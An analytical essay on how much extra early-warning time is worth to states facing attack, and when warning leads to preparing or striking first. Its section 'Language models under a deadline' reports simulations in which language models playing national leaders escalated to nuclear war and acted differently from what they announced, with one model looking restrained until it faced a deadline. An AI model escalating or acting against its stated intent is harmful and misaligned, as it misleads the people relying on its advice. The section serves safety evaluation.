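# The value of early warning time when rival states adopt AI

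## How much is one more hour or day of warning worth?

Early warning is advance notice of a danger, such as an attack by another state. Strategic warning comes weeks to years ahead and shows that a threat is forming. Tactical warning comes minutes to days ahead and shows that a particular attack is imminent or already under way, as when radar detects missiles in flight. Analysts look for indicators, which are observable signs, such as troop movements, that make an attack more likely. States pay heavily for satellites, radar and spies to learn of an attack a little sooner, and many now hope that AI will give them extra time.

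A warning has value only if someone acts differently because of it. Meteorologists built a simple model on this idea about a century ago, and it is still the cleanest way to value a forecast. The model doesn't include how early the warning comes, so valuing an extra hour takes one more step.

### The cost-loss rule

On a cold night, a road authority has to decide whether to grit a road. Gritting costs C whether or not ice forms. Not gritting costs nothing if the road stays clear and L if ice forms. If the probability of ice is p, not gritting costs pL on average, so gritting is cheaper when p > C/L. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces this rule to Ångström in 1922 and lists some of the few C/L ratios that researchers have estimated: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. At 0.125, the authority should grit even when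 the odds against ice are almost seven to one.

The same forecast can therefore be worth a lot to one user and nothing to another. Richardson tested yes-or-no rain forecasts made five days ahead for the winter of 2001–02. Users with a cost-loss ratio near 0.3 got up to 40% of the benefit that perfect forecasts would have brought. Users below 0.2 got no benefit because they did better by always protecting than by following the forecast, and users above 0.6 got none because they did better by never protecting. The benefit is greatest for a user whose ratio equals the event's usual frequency, since without a forecast that user has no reason to prefer protecting or not protecting.

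Developers of AI forecasting systems use the same measure. *GenCast* (2023), which describes a machine-learning weather model from Google DeepMind, and *MW-Nowcast* (2026), which describes a system that predicts extreme rain up to six hours ahead, both report "relative economic value". A forecast scores 0 if it is worth no more to the user than knowing the long-run frequencies, and 1 if it is worth as much as a perfect forecast. The score can fall below 0 if following the forecast costs more than ignoring it.

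A state that fears an attack faces the road authority's choice, except that preparation rarely removes the whole loss. The state should therefore divide the cost of preparing by the loss that preparation avoids. As an illustrative example with invented numbers, suppose that mobilising the army costs 6, and that an attack causes a loss of 100 if the army is unprepared and 40 if it is mobilised. Mobilising then saves 60 when an attack comes, so the state should mobilise when the probability of attack exceeds 6/60, or 0.1. At that threshold, nine in ten mobilisations will meet no attack, and the policy will still break even.

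The rule assumes that a single number can express every consequence and that the decision-maker cares only about the long-run average, as Richardson points out. Governments mostly don't treat war that way. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, worked through a case with a cost-loss ratio of one in ten and a hazard that strikes on one day in thirty. Average losses were lowest when the system raised an alarm on 8% of the quiet days, but the risk of a very large total loss was lowest at 23%. So a government that fears one ruinous attack more than a run of wasted mobilisations has reason to act when the probability of attack is somewhat below 0.1.

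### Putting time into the rule

Lead time is the time between when decision-makers receive a warning and when the event it warns of occurs. Response time is how long they need to check the warning, decide what to do and carry it out. The margin is lead time minus response time, and they can complete a protective step in time only if the margin is zero or more.

In the illustrative example, mobilising takes 48 hours. For simplicity, suppose that this includes checking and deciding, and that a half-finished mobilisation protects nothing. A warning 47 hours ahead has a margin of minus one hour and saves nothing. One more hour of warning brings the margin to zero and saves 60, but another hour after that saves nothing more. Extra lead time helps only when it raises the margin from below zero to zero or above.

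Nobody knows beforehand how much notice a particular attack will give, so the worth of an extra hour is an average over many possible attacks. Let lead time follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 12 hours. If the mean is 60 hours, the 48-hour requirement lies one standard deviation below it, and 84.1% of warnings come early enough. Adding six hours moves the mean to 66. The requirement now lies one and a half standard deviations below the mean, and 93.3% of warnings come early enough. The gain is

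(0.9332 − 0.8413) × 60 ≈ 5.5 per attack.

Start from a mean of 84 hours instead, and the same six hours move the requirement from three standard deviations below the mean to three and a half:

(0.99977 − 0.99865) × 60 ≈ 0.07 per attack.

The cost of mobilising cancels out in both sums because the state pays it whether or not the army is ready in time. With the same army, losses and improvement in warning, the second state gains about one eightieth as much as the first.

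| Mean lead time (hours) | Chance that mobilisation finishes | Expected loss per attack | Saved by six more hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 16% | 96.5 | 9.0 |
| 48 | 50% | 76.0 | 11.5 |
| 60 | 84% | 55.5 | 5.5 |
| 72 | 98% | 47.4 | 1.0 |
| 84 | 99.9% | 46.1 | 0.07 |

*Illustrative example. The expected loss includes the 6 spent on mobilising.*

The total worth of warning is the expected loss that the whole system avoids compared with having no warning, while its marginal worth is the further loss avoided by adding a little more lead time. Ignoring false alarms, the total worth is 44.5 per attack at a mean warning time of 60 hours and 53.9 at a mean of 84. The state with 84 hours has the more valuable system but would gain almost nothing from extending it, so the system's total worth is a bad argument for buying more warning.

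A few more hours of warning are also worth nothing at the low end of the scale, unless they raise the mean lead time above about 33 hours. Below that point, mobilisation finishes in fewer than one case in ten, so even if an attack is certain, the state would spend 6 for less than a one-in-ten chance of saving 60. It would lose on average, so it should not start mobilising.

The reliability of warnings can matter more than their length. Halving the standard deviation to 6 hours while keeping the mean at 60 means 97.7% of warnings come early enough. This reduces the average loss per attack by 8.2, compared with 5.5 from six more hours of warning. The bell curve is also an optimistic assumption. If one attack in twenty comes with no warning at all, improving the warnings for the other nineteen does not reduce the loss of 100 from that attack.

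### Several steps, several thresholds

Real states can respond to a warning in more than one way. Add two steps to the illustrative example: dispersing aircraft, which takes 6 hours and saves 10, and evacuating border towns, which takes 96 hours, costs 1 and saves 15. Suppose the savings add up. The damage from an attack then falls in uneven steps as lead time increases: it is 100 with less than 6 hours' notice, 90 between 6 and 48 hours, 30 between 48 and 96, and 15 beyond 96.

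This changes the assessment of the state with 84 hours. Six more hours still add only 0.07 through mobilisation, but they also raise the chance of finishing the evacuation from 16% to 31%, which adds another 2.2. Whether more warning is worth obtaining depends on how far away the next step is and how big it is, so it can't be judged from the claim that warning has "improved by six hours" alone.

American military bases in the path of a hurricane prepare in steps like these. Calvo's *What's an accurate hurricane forecast worth* describes readiness levels that rise from securing facilities to evacuating personnel and moving ships and aircraft. It reports that a team led by Sneh Gulati and Buck Sampson estimated the savings from forecasts at about $200,000 per storm at smaller bases and more than $70 million at larger ones. Part of that gap must come from size, but a base with ships and aircraft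 also has more steps it can take because of a forecast.

### What longer tornado warnings did

The best-known test of whether longer warning saves people comes from tornadoes. *Tornado Warnings, Lead Times, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2008) covers tornadoes in the contiguous United States between 1986 and 2002. More than 18,000 tornadoes occurred in that period, and about 300 of them killed someone, according to Live Science's *Early Tornado Warnings Not Always Helpful*. The study used regressions of casualty counts, which Simmons describes in *The Economic and Societal Impacts of Tornadoes*, a set of slides using a slightly longer run of data. The models control for the tornado's strength and path length, the time of day, the month, the day of the week, and the economics and demographics of the counties it crossed. They group lead times into bands (1–5 minutes, 6–10, 11–15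 and so on) and compare each band with no warning.

Tornado warnings consistently reduced injuries, by about 32% on average and by more than 40% in some lead-time bands. Deaths fell as lead time rose to about 15 minutes, but beyond that they were higher than with no warning. Simmons and Sutter gave little weight to that last result because it depended on five killer tornadoes.

There are several possible explanations. Simmons told Live Science that the largest storms stay on the ground longest and are the easiest to detect, so they almost inevitably come with long lead times. If so, the long warnings did no harm and only coincided with the worst storms. He added that a house without a reinforced safe room gives so little protection against the most violent tornadoes that an hour's warning is little better than two minutes'. A more worrying possibility is that people use the extra time badly.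 When he spoke, tornadoes had just killed 23 people in Oklahoma and Missouri. Eight of them were in cars, though Simmons did not know whether they had been trying to outrun the storm. Black and Ashley, in *The Relationship between Tornadic and Nontornadic Convective Wind Fatalities and Warnings*, report another suggestion from Simmons and Sutter's earlier work: when no tornado appears soon after a warning, people may conclude that it was a false alarm.

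Later data favour the first explanation, or at least show how strong the effect behind it is. *Tornado Warnings, Lead Times, and Death*, by Chatwin, Brooks and Klockow McClain, uses records up to 2023. From October 2007 on, about 2.2% of warned tornadoes killed someone, against 0.8% of unwarned ones. Warned tornadoes were deadlier because forecasters catch strong tornadoes more often, and strong tornadoes made up 93% of the warned ones that killed. Chatwin and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship between lead time and death. However, their comparison of lead-time bands does not control for tornado strength and is based on only 298 deadly tornadoes, so it could easily miss a moderate benefit.

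The first 15 minutes of warning seem to help, and nobody has shown that more time saves more lives. The apparent harm from longer warnings is probably an artefact. The threshold argument predicts roughly this levelling off for people who protect themselves mainly by getting to a cellar or an inner room. Between 2000 and 2004, 45.5% of tornadoes came with no warning or at most five minutes. Simmons calculates that giving 6 to 15 minutes' warning of those tornadoes could cut deaths by 21% and injuries by 15%, which fits the same pattern.

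Much longer warnings may bring a second gain by giving people time to leave. In Simmons's figures, people in mobile homes suffered 43% of tornado deaths, although such homes made up only 7.6% of American housing, and their only real protection is to leave. Ugarov (2023), in *Lives Saved versus Time Lost*, asked about 1,100 people how they would respond to a tornado warning at home. More than 90% expected to do something, whether they had the standard notice or 40 minutes. With 40 minutes, fewer planned to shelter at home, and more planned to look for further information or drive away. That could save a family in a mobile home but endanger one in a brick house. These are survey answers, and people may behave differently when a tornado is approaching.

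Much of this also applies to warning of an adversary's attack. The 15-minute figure doesn't, since it reflects how long Americans take to reach shelter, but there is still a threshold because any protective step takes time. The data can also mislead in the same way. A large invasion takes more preparation than a raid and is harder to hide, so long warnings will tend to precede the worst attacks, and a naive count of past crises could make warning look useless or harmful. Extra time can also be used badly here, and the stakes are higher because a state can use the extra hours to strike first.

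The assumption that a threat stays the same while people prepare for it holds for tornadoes but fails for rival states. A household's preparations don't affect when a tornado arrives, but a rival that sees its target mobilising may call off the attack, in which case the warning was worth more than the 60 in the illustrative example. The rival may also attack early, before the army is ready, or learn to conceal its preparations and so shorten the lead time. The tornado studies don't show which of these responses is most likely. The bell curve in the example describes a rival's present habits, which can change in response to the warning system.

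### Earlier or more accurate

An extra hour of warning usually comes with some loss in quality, which the discussion so far has left out. Evidence accumulates as an event approaches, so one way to warn earlier is to rely on less evidence. Tornado forecasters have made the opposite trade. After the deadly outbreak of 2011, the US National Weather Service came under pressure to reduce false alarms, and Chatwin and colleagues suggest that forecasters did so by waiting until they were more certain. The share of tornadoes with no advance warning rose from 34% in the four years up to 2011 to 47% in the years since, and typical lead times shortened.

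Hurricanes show the price more exactly. Regnier and Harr, in *Information Forecasting for Hurricane Preparation*, simulated 10,000 storm tracks from 53 years of records. They asked how often a city would prepare for nothing if it insisted on catching 90% of the storms that were going to hit it. For a preparation that takes 24 hours, the answer was 36% of threatening storms at Norfolk, Virginia, and 48% at Miami. The rate fell as the required lead time fell, but only below about 40 hours. Beyond that it was flat: a city that needs 60 hours gains little accuracy by getting down to 50. The model was crude, as Regnier and Harr acknowledge, and knew nothing of the day's weather. For typical evacuation times, *Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty* puts the price higher still. Officials who accept at most a 10% chance of failing to evacuate before a hurricane strikes must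 expect at least 76% of their evacuations to be false alarms, and in some places more than 90%. (That is a share of evacuations, while the Norfolk and Miami figures are shares of all threatening storms.)

The plain cost-loss rule assumes the decision must be made now, but someone who can decide again tomorrow can also wait. Jewson, Scher and Messori (2020), in *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast*, use the example of an outdoor event on Saturday. Cancelling is cheap on Thursday, costs more on Friday, and costs most in the rain on Saturday. To decide on Thursday, the organiser needs to know both the probability of rain and how likely Friday's forecast is to change the decision, which requires probabilities of probabilities. Messori, Jewson and Scher (2021), in *Decide now or wait for the next forecast*, tested the resulting procedure on real temperature forecasts, and it beat three simpler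 rules in most settings.

The illustrative example shows what waiting does to the value of lead time. Suppose that the probability of attack stands at 0.2 and that another intelligence report is due in 12 hours. There is one chance in four that the report will raise the probability to 0.65 and three in four that it will lower it to 0.05. If time is no object, mobilising at once gives an expected loss of 6 + 0.2 × 40 = 14. Waiting means mobilising only on the bad report:

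¼ × (6 + 0.65 × 40) + ¾ × (0.05 × 100) = 11.75.

Waiting saves 2.25 per warning, because three times in four the state avoids a mobilisation that was no longer worth its cost. When the lead time is uncertain again, the better choice depends on its mean. With a mean of 60 hours, a 12-hour delay cuts the chance of finishing from 84% to 50%, and the expected loss is 16.6 from waiting and 15.9 from mobilising at once. With a mean of 66 hours, both choices lose 14.8. With a mean of 84 hours, waiting is better, with a loss of 12.0 compared with 14.0. The 0.07 calculated earlier therefore applies to a state that mobilises as soon as it has a warning, and understates how much a state gains from long lead times if it uses the spare time to check.

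The value of waiting depends on how much the information improves in the meantime. Regnier and Harr (2006), in *A Dynamic Decision Model Applied to Hurricane Landfall*, imagine two officials, one in Miami and one in Norfolk, each facing a major hurricane 36 hours away with a 30% chance of hurricane-force winds. The Miami official may as well order the evacuation at once because the forecast will hardly improve over the next 12 hours, while in Norfolk it will improve a great deal and it could be right to wait. In their paper, planning around expected forecast improvements saves at most 8% compared with applying the plain rule afresh at each forecast. An intelligence service would find such planning harder than either official, because it seldom has 53 years of records from which to estimate how much uncertainty the next report will resolve.

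A state can also improve the margin by responding faster, which avoids the trade altogether. *What Is Six Hours Worth* (Regnier, 2020) used National Hurricane Center forecasts from 2014 to 2018 to study emergency managers who must decide 48 to 72 hours ahead. In some regions, every six hours they cut from the time they need can lower the false alarm rate by more than 10%. Similarly, if the illustrative army learns to mobilise in 42 hours instead of 48, the state saves 5.5 per attack at a mean lead time of 60 hours, exactly as much as six more hours of warning would have saved. It can also use the six hours to wait for better evidence. The state largely controls its own response time, while lead time depends partly on how well the rival hides.

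## When does earlier warning lead a state to strike first, and when to prepare?

So far, the state in the illustrative example could only mobilise or do nothing. A state that expects an attack can also attack first. This is preemption if it attacks because it believes the enemy's attack is imminent. In a preventive war, by contrast, a state attacks because it expects to be weaker later, whether or not anyone is about to attack it. Extra warning time could lead a state either to prepare or to strike first, since it gives the state more time to do both.

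### Waiting, preparing or striking

Once the state has the warning, it estimates that the rival will attack with probability q. With the same invented losses as before, its average loss is 100q if it waits and 6 + 40q if it mobilises in time. Suppose that it loses 50 if it strikes first, whatever the rival was going to do. The strike starts a war, but on better terms than the rival would have allowed.

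If there is no time to mobilise, the state expects to lose 100q by waiting and 50 by striking, so it should strike when q exceeds 0.5. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, compared the same two options for the United States and the Soviet Union. He called the threshold the "critical risk" and argued that each side should want the other's to be high. A Soviet government with a low critical risk could reasonably attack on ambiguous evidence, which any warning system sometimes produces. His example was a proposal to put unprotected, slow-reacting American missiles in Europe. A Soviet first strike would destroy most of them, so they would add little to American retaliation, but they could do great damage if the United States fired first. Soviet leaders would therefore have more to lose by waiting, and their critical risk would fall.

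If the state has time to mobilise, its expected loss from not striking is 6 + 40q instead of 100q. Striking first, with a loss of 50, would be better only if q exceeded 44/40, or 1.1, which is impossible for a probability. Even if an attack is certain, mobilising and then fighting brings a loss of only 46. Mobilising is therefore the better option, even though the rival is as threatening as before and the loss from a first strike is the same.

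Earlier warning can also reduce the loss from striking first. Satellite images of an army assembling show where to hit it, and an army is easier to hit before it has finished assembling. If the loss from striking is 30 instead of 50, striking beats mobilising when q exceeds 24/40, or 0.6. The state should then wait when q is below 0.1, mobilise between 0.1 and 0.6, and strike above 0.6. If the loss from striking is more than 46, which is the loss from mobilising when an attack is certain, a state with time to mobilise never has a reason to strike.

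These thresholds apply if mobilisation is certain to finish in time. The table below instead uses the uncertain lead times from the earlier calculation, and is for a state that can strike immediately.

| Mean lead time (hours) | Mobilising beats waiting above q = | Striking is best above q =, if it costs 50 | Striking is best above q =, if it costs 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | never best | 0.50 | 0.30 |
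| 48 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| 60 | 0.12 | 0.89 | 0.48 |
| 72 | 0.10 | never best | 0.58 |
| 84 | 0.10 | never best | 0.60 |

*Illustrative example. The standard deviation of lead time is 12 hours.*

More lead time raises the threshold for striking in both of the right-hand columns. With a strike that costs 50, the threshold reaches 1 at a mean of about 66 hours. Raising the mean from 60 hours to 66, which saved 5.5 per attack in the earlier calculation, therefore also removes the last cases in which the state should strike. But a new warning system may lower the cost of a strike as well as lengthen the lead time. If it raises the mean from 60 hours to 84 and cuts the cost of a strike from 50 to 30, the threshold falls from 0.89 to 0.60, so the state is readier to strike even though it has an extra day to prepare.

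So the kind of information that provides the extra time matters. An intercepted order to attack doesn't help a state aim its weapons, but continuous tracking of a rival's missile launchers supplies a list of targets along with the lead time.

Assigning the same loss of 50 to every strike also makes striking look better than it should, because a state that attacks a rival with no plans to attack has started a needless war. If the loss is 80 for a mistaken strike and still 50 for a correct one, the threshold for striking with no time to mobilise rises from 0.5 to 0.62.

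### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

The example treats q as fixed, but the rival is making the same calculation and may attack mainly because it fears an attack. Thomas Schelling, an economist who became one of the main theorists of nuclear strategy, asked in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958) whether each side's fear could increase the other's. The paper became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960).

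Schelling begins with a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks the householder is about to, and the householder may shoot because he thinks the burglar expects him to. It seems that a small temptation to shoot first could grow with each round of second-guessing until one of them fires.

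Schelling found that fear of a surprise attack doesn't build up gradually if both sides are calm and well informed. It either leaves each side's probability of attacking unchanged or makes both certain to attack. In his model, each side gets 1 for peace, 0.5 for a successful surprise attack, −0.5 for suffering one and 0 if both attack at once. Each side also has a fixed probability of attacking when it shouldn't, through irrationality or accident, and both sides know both probabilities. If each probability is 0.2, restraint is worth 0.64 to each side and a surprise attack is worth 0.4, so neither attacks deliberately. If one side's probability rises above 0.5, the other does better by attacking. The first side knows this, so it attacks too.

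The outcome is different if people shoot from nerves, because each man's nervousness makes the other more nervous. Schelling then showed that calm states with imperfect warning systems can get into the same spiral. A warning system can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, so that the state does nothing, or a seagull for a plane, so that the state attacks by mistake. With a given system, making one error rarer makes the other more common. A state that thinks an attack has become more likely will therefore act on weaker evidence, which makes a mistaken attack more likely. Its rival then has more to fear and tends to act on weaker evidence too. This process may level off or keep escalating, depending on the parameter values.

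Even if this process settles, both sides end up worse off than if both had insisted on stronger evidence. Schelling works out an extreme case in which both sides must use identical warning systems, are equally likely to attack deliberately, and value peace above a successful surprise attack. Their best bargain is then to have no warning system at all.

The argument depends on what a state does after an alarm. In Schelling's model it attacks, so every false alarm starts a war. In the illustrative example, a false alarm usually leads the state to mobilise, at a loss of 6. Time to prepare weakens the spiral because it lets the state respond to doubtful evidence without attacking, although the mobilisation may still frighten the rival.

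Schelling doubted that two rivals could enforce an agreement to be slower to attack, since neither can see the rule the other will use to interpret its sensors. He thought both sides could instead pay for systems that are better at telling seagulls from planes, and that the richer side might gain by paying for its rival's. But he noted that some improvements would not help, because they could lead a state to tolerate more false alarms.

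A state can even gain by losing the ability to launch a surprise attack. Suppose state A has a 0.6 probability of attacking when it shouldn't, and state B has a 0.2 probability. B is tempted to strike first, A knows this, and both attack and get a payoff of 0. If B clearly could not achieve surprise, its payoff would be 0 from attacking and 0.08 from waiting. B would therefore wait, and both states would be better off.

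In *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, a later formal study, Powell (1989) also finds that an advantage in striking first is not enough to cause a war. He accepts that a first strike may seem "the least of evils" when war looks likely enough. But he describes games that are completely stable despite the first-strike advantage, and he identifies four general conditions that ensure this stability.

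Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War* reaches a similar view through a bargaining argument. War is costly, so there is normally a range of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting. A first-strike advantage narrows this range by raising what each side could get by attacking. The advantage eliminates the range only if it outweighs the costs of war, which rarely happens. But even a narrower range leaves less room for error when two governments disagree about who would win.

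Some danger of a nuclear first strike may prevent smaller wars. In the model in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024), the probability of conventional war falls dramatically when either side has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons. Schelling made the same point by noting that a canoe can be safer than a rowboat if the passengers sit still for fear of tipping it over. This danger gives governments a reason to avoid crises, but it is little help to a government already in one.

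### Preparations that a state cannot hold

Schelling returned to the subject in *Arms and Influence* (1966), with more attention to haste. Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation is one in which each side thinks it can win* (2026) reproduces long passages from the book. Schelling's main example is 1914, when the continental armies depended on reservists and railways. The army that reached the frontier first would have an advantage, and mobilisation was very hard to pause once it had begun. A country also took the same steps to prepare its defence as it would to attack. Russia could mobilise fully and alarm Germany, or it could mobilise only against Austria and be unable to switch to full mobilisation if Germany attacked.

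Gavin notes in *Crisis Instability and Preemption* that recent scholarship has challenged the older view that rigid mobilisation schedules caused the First World War. Schelling's mechanism could still operate in another crisis, but 1914 is weaker evidence for it than he supposed.

He also imagined the same countries as islands, each separated from its worst enemy by a hundred miles of rough water. A defender who saw the enemy's troops embarking could attack the ships at sea and fight the survivors on the beaches. The country that waited would have the advantage, so warning would lead states to prepare. In Europe as it was, early warning of the same attack gave them a reason to hurry.

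Any preparation that a state can't keep up creates a similar problem, because leaders may feel that they must act before their readiness runs out. Bombers that take off on warning have to return, with tired crews and little fuel, and are then more vulnerable than if they had stayed on the ground. Missiles in early designs that used refrigerated fuel might not have stayed ready for long once fuelled. People can't stay in shelters indefinitely. Israel's army consists largely of reservists, and calling them up takes most of the able-bodied workforce away from its jobs. Once mobilised, Israel would have to choose between striking before enemy forces had assembled and waiting to see whether both sides could stand down. Its government faced this choice in the weeks before it struck first in June 1967.

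In the illustrative example, a state whose army can stay mobilised expects to lose 40q by waiting for the attack. That is never more than 40, so the state has no reason to strike first and lose 50. But suppose the army has to stand down after two weeks and the danger hasn't passed. The state would then lose 100 in an attack, as it would have before mobilising, so it does better to strike before standing down if q exceeds 0.5. Extra lead time doesn't help if the army mobilises at the first warning, since it will also have to stand down earlier. The state has to delay mobilising, or use the time to find a way of staying ready for longer.

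A state whose forces can survive a surprise attack largely avoids the problem. Schelling argued that warning and survivability are partly substitutes and compete for the same money. Radar might give a government the minutes it needs to fire its missiles before it loses them. A government whose missiles are in submarines or hardened silos can wait and check, and doesn't have to consider launch on warning (firing on sensor reports before any warhead has landed). Its rival can be calmer too, knowing that the government isn't under pressure to fire. If neither side needs to fire first, both can follow the rule "When in doubt, wait." Schelling's essay *Meteors, Mischief, and War* describes a force that can survive as perhaps the most important requirement of all. In the example, if better protection cut the loss from a surprise attack from 100 to below 50, the state would have no reason to strike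 first even with no warning.

### When preparing alarms the rival

Suppose now that mobilising raises the probability of attack from q to q + 0.1, because the rival can't tell whether the army is preparing to defend or to invade. The expected loss from mobilising is then 6 + 40(q + 0.1), or 10 + 40q. Mobilising is better than waiting only when q exceeds 10/60, or about 0.17, compared with 0.1 when it didn't affect the rival's decision. If q is between 0.1 and 0.17, the state should mobilise if the rival won't notice and wait if it will. Alarming the rival also makes mobilising worse relative to striking first. If striking first means a loss of 30, the threshold for doing so drops from 0.6 to 0.5.

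Schelling's all-or-nothing result suggests that the rival's behaviour may change abruptly. The rival attacks once its own estimate of the danger passes some threshold, so a mobilisation causes war only if it pushes the estimate past that threshold. On this reading, the increase of 0.1 reflects the state's uncertainty about its rival. There is about one chance in ten that this mobilisation will push the rival's estimate past the threshold.

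A preparation that doesn't alarm the rival saves the state 0.1 × 40, or 4, each time it replaces a mobilisation. If it protects equally well, the state should therefore be willing to pay up to 10 for it, instead of 6. The state can also accept less protection for the same cost. When q is 0.2, a quiet step that costs 6 and saves 40 in an attack does as well as a mobilisation that costs 6, saves 60 and alarms the rival.

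It isn't always obvious which preparations will alarm a rival. Schelling pointed out that anti-missile defences are constantly ready and fire only at objects overhead, so a government doesn't have to do anything dramatic with them in a crisis. Moving the population into shelters works best before a war begins, so a rival may take it as a sign that the government intends to start one, even though it sounds more defensive. The Soviet Union apparently avoided any drastic alert during the Cuban missile crisis, possibly so as not to make matters worse.

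Reversible preparations also let a state act on weaker warnings. If it recovers half the cost of mobilising when no attack comes, and the rival isn't alarmed, the threshold for mobilising falls from 0.1 to about 0.05. If the state can also stand down without becoming more vulnerable, it doesn't face pressure to strike before its readiness lapses.

Extra lead time makes both kinds of preparation easier to use. An army that needs 48 hours to mobilise and has 84 hours' notice can spend the first 36 checking the warning, negotiating and taking quiet steps that are easy to undo. It can delay the call-up, which everyone will see, until the evidence is better. With only 48 hours' notice, it would have to start the call-up immediately.

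A visible mobilisation, however, may persuade the rival to call off its attack, and a state that prepares in secret gives up this benefit. If mobilising lowers the probability of attack by 0.1, or to zero when it was already below 0.1, the threshold for mobilising falls to 0.06. But a state cannot always deter safely, since Schelling thought that a show of readiness impresses an enemy only if it is costly or risky. So a state should prepare openly against an opportunist and quietly against a rival that is itself afraid. Early warning of troop movements does little to help the state distinguish between them, because both kinds of rival move troops.

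Wars that begin from mutual alarm seem to be uncommon. An essay from the Carnegie Council cites the political scientist Dan Reiter, who counted only three preemptive wars in a century: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea and the Six-Day War of 1967. According to the essay, such wars are rare because governments are seldom sure whether the other side's mobilisation is aggressive or defensive. This uncertainty makes preparations alarming, but it also keeps q below the level at which a strike would make sense.

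*Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* counts both kinds of war and gives a much higher figure than Reiter, with a best estimate of 29% of the 79 major interstate wars since the Napoleonic Wars. The two don't contradict each other, because Reiter leaves out preventive wars. His count may be too high if the historians who reject the timetable explanation of the war in 1914 are right. Neither count includes the times governments came close to striking but held back.

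### Language models under a deadline

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) simulated nuclear crises using pairs of language models drawn from GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move and announced an intention. They then acted simultaneously, and their actions did not have to match their announcements. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, which Payne scored as 1000, although the models saw only verbal descriptions. Moves at the nuclear level carried a 5% to 15% risk of accidental escalation.

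Nine of the 21 games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and if neither side had won by then, the side with more territory won.

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against the other models, and the median of its highest moves was 175, which stands for deploying tactical nuclear weapons without using them. With a deadline, it won six of eight games, and the median rose to 900, in the range of threats to destroy cities. Claude won all six of its games without a deadline but only two of six with one. Half of the deadline games ended within two turns of the deadline. A model's move reached all-out nuclear war three times, always in a deadline game. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the accident rule raised two already extreme moves by GPT-5.2 to that level.

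These results fit the idea that time pressure favours striking, but the games did not isolate time pressure. The deadline games also had different scenarios, and Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the two effects. In one scenario, the models read that the side that struck first would probably survive and that failing to act preemptively meant certain destruction. Two of the three moves to all-out war came in that scenario. In terms of the example, its prompt set q close to 1 and left out the option of preparing, so a strike was close to what the instructions called for. Even so, in one game with this scenario, Claude's written reasoning included the possibility that each side was mistaking the other's defensive preparations for a planned first strike, and Claude chose to de-escalate.

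The rules also encouraged aggression. The more aggressive move gained territory, and the game stopped at the deadline, so a losing model could try a nuclear strike on the last turn without facing the aftermath, as a real government would have to. The deadlines also differed from short warning time, because a deadline was the time by which a player had to win, while warning time is how long a state has before its rival attacks.

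The results are weak evidence about governments for other reasons too. Payne says that 21 games are too few for robust statistical confidence in all the findings. The models had no cabinets, allies or voters to answer to, and none of them chose any of the eight concessions on offer. Real leaders do make concessions, as Khrushchev did when he withdrew Soviet missiles from Cuba. The results are more useful to a defence ministry considering taking advice from a language model. GPT-5.2 looked restrained until it had a deadline, and Payne concludes that safety tests should vary the time pressure as well as the scenario and the opponent.

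## What have states done with the warning they had?

The state in the illustrative example starts mobilising as soon as the probability of attack justifies the cost. Real governments have often received a warning and not mobilised, sometimes even when they had plenty of time. The records of NATO's planning for war in Europe, Israel's war of October 1973 and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 are detailed enough to compare the warning time with the time needed to respond.

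### NATO's days of notice

In the 1980s, NATO prepared for an invasion of West Germany by the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's alliance with its Eastern European satellites. Both alliances kept many divisions under strength in peacetime, so the Pact would have needed time to call up reservists and move them forward, and NATO would have needed time to do the same once it noticed.

In the CIA's *Warning of War in Europe* (1984), US intelligence agencies estimated that NATO would have more warning of a larger Warsaw Pact attack, because it would take longer to prepare. An attack by two "fronts" (the Soviet term for groups of armies), with about 40 divisions, would take at least five or six days to prepare. Three fronts, with about 60 divisions, would take at least eight or nine days, and five fronts, with 85 to 90 divisions, at least 15. The agencies expected to report the preparations within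 a day or two of their start, so NATO would have at least 4, 7 or 13 days, respectively, to decide and act.

Whether that was enough depends on how fast NATO could respond. According to a fuller text of the CIA estimate, released in 2016, Soviet planners thought the United States could send six divisions and 60 squadrons of aircraft to Europe within 10 days, and that NATO as a whole could add about 50 divisions within 30 days. These are Soviet beliefs as American analysts understood them, so they give only a rough idea of NATO's response time.

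Five years later, the agencies expected to give much more warning. In a September 1989 update, which appears in the same collection as the CIA's *Trends and Developments in Warsaw Pact Theater Forces and Doctrine* (1989), they expected to give four to five weeks' warning of the most likely attack. In *The Direction of Change in the Warsaw Pact*, the National Intelligence Council (1990), which coordinates the agencies' joint estimates, put the figure at 40 to 50 days once the Soviet Union had made its announced troop cuts.

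| Estimate | NATO's notice (days) | Margin for six US divisions (days) | Margin for 50 NATO divisions (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984, two fronts | 4 | −6 | −26 |
| 1984, three fronts | 7 | −3 | −23 |
| 1984, five fronts | 13 | 3 | −17 |
| 1989, before Soviet cuts | 28 to 35 | 18 to 25 | −2 to 5 |
| 1989, after Soviet cuts | 40 to 50 | 30 to 40 | 10 to 20 |

*The 1984 rows give the least notice of a hurried attack, and the 1989 rows the notice of the likeliest attack. The margins assume 10 days for the US divisions and 30 for the NATO divisions.*

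Divisions arrive one after another, so a negative margin here means the reinforcement would be incomplete but still useful. Even so, the value of extra time varied widely. Increasing the warning from 4 days to 7 would not have let NATO finish either step, while increasing it from 7 to 13 would have allowed all the American divisions to arrive.

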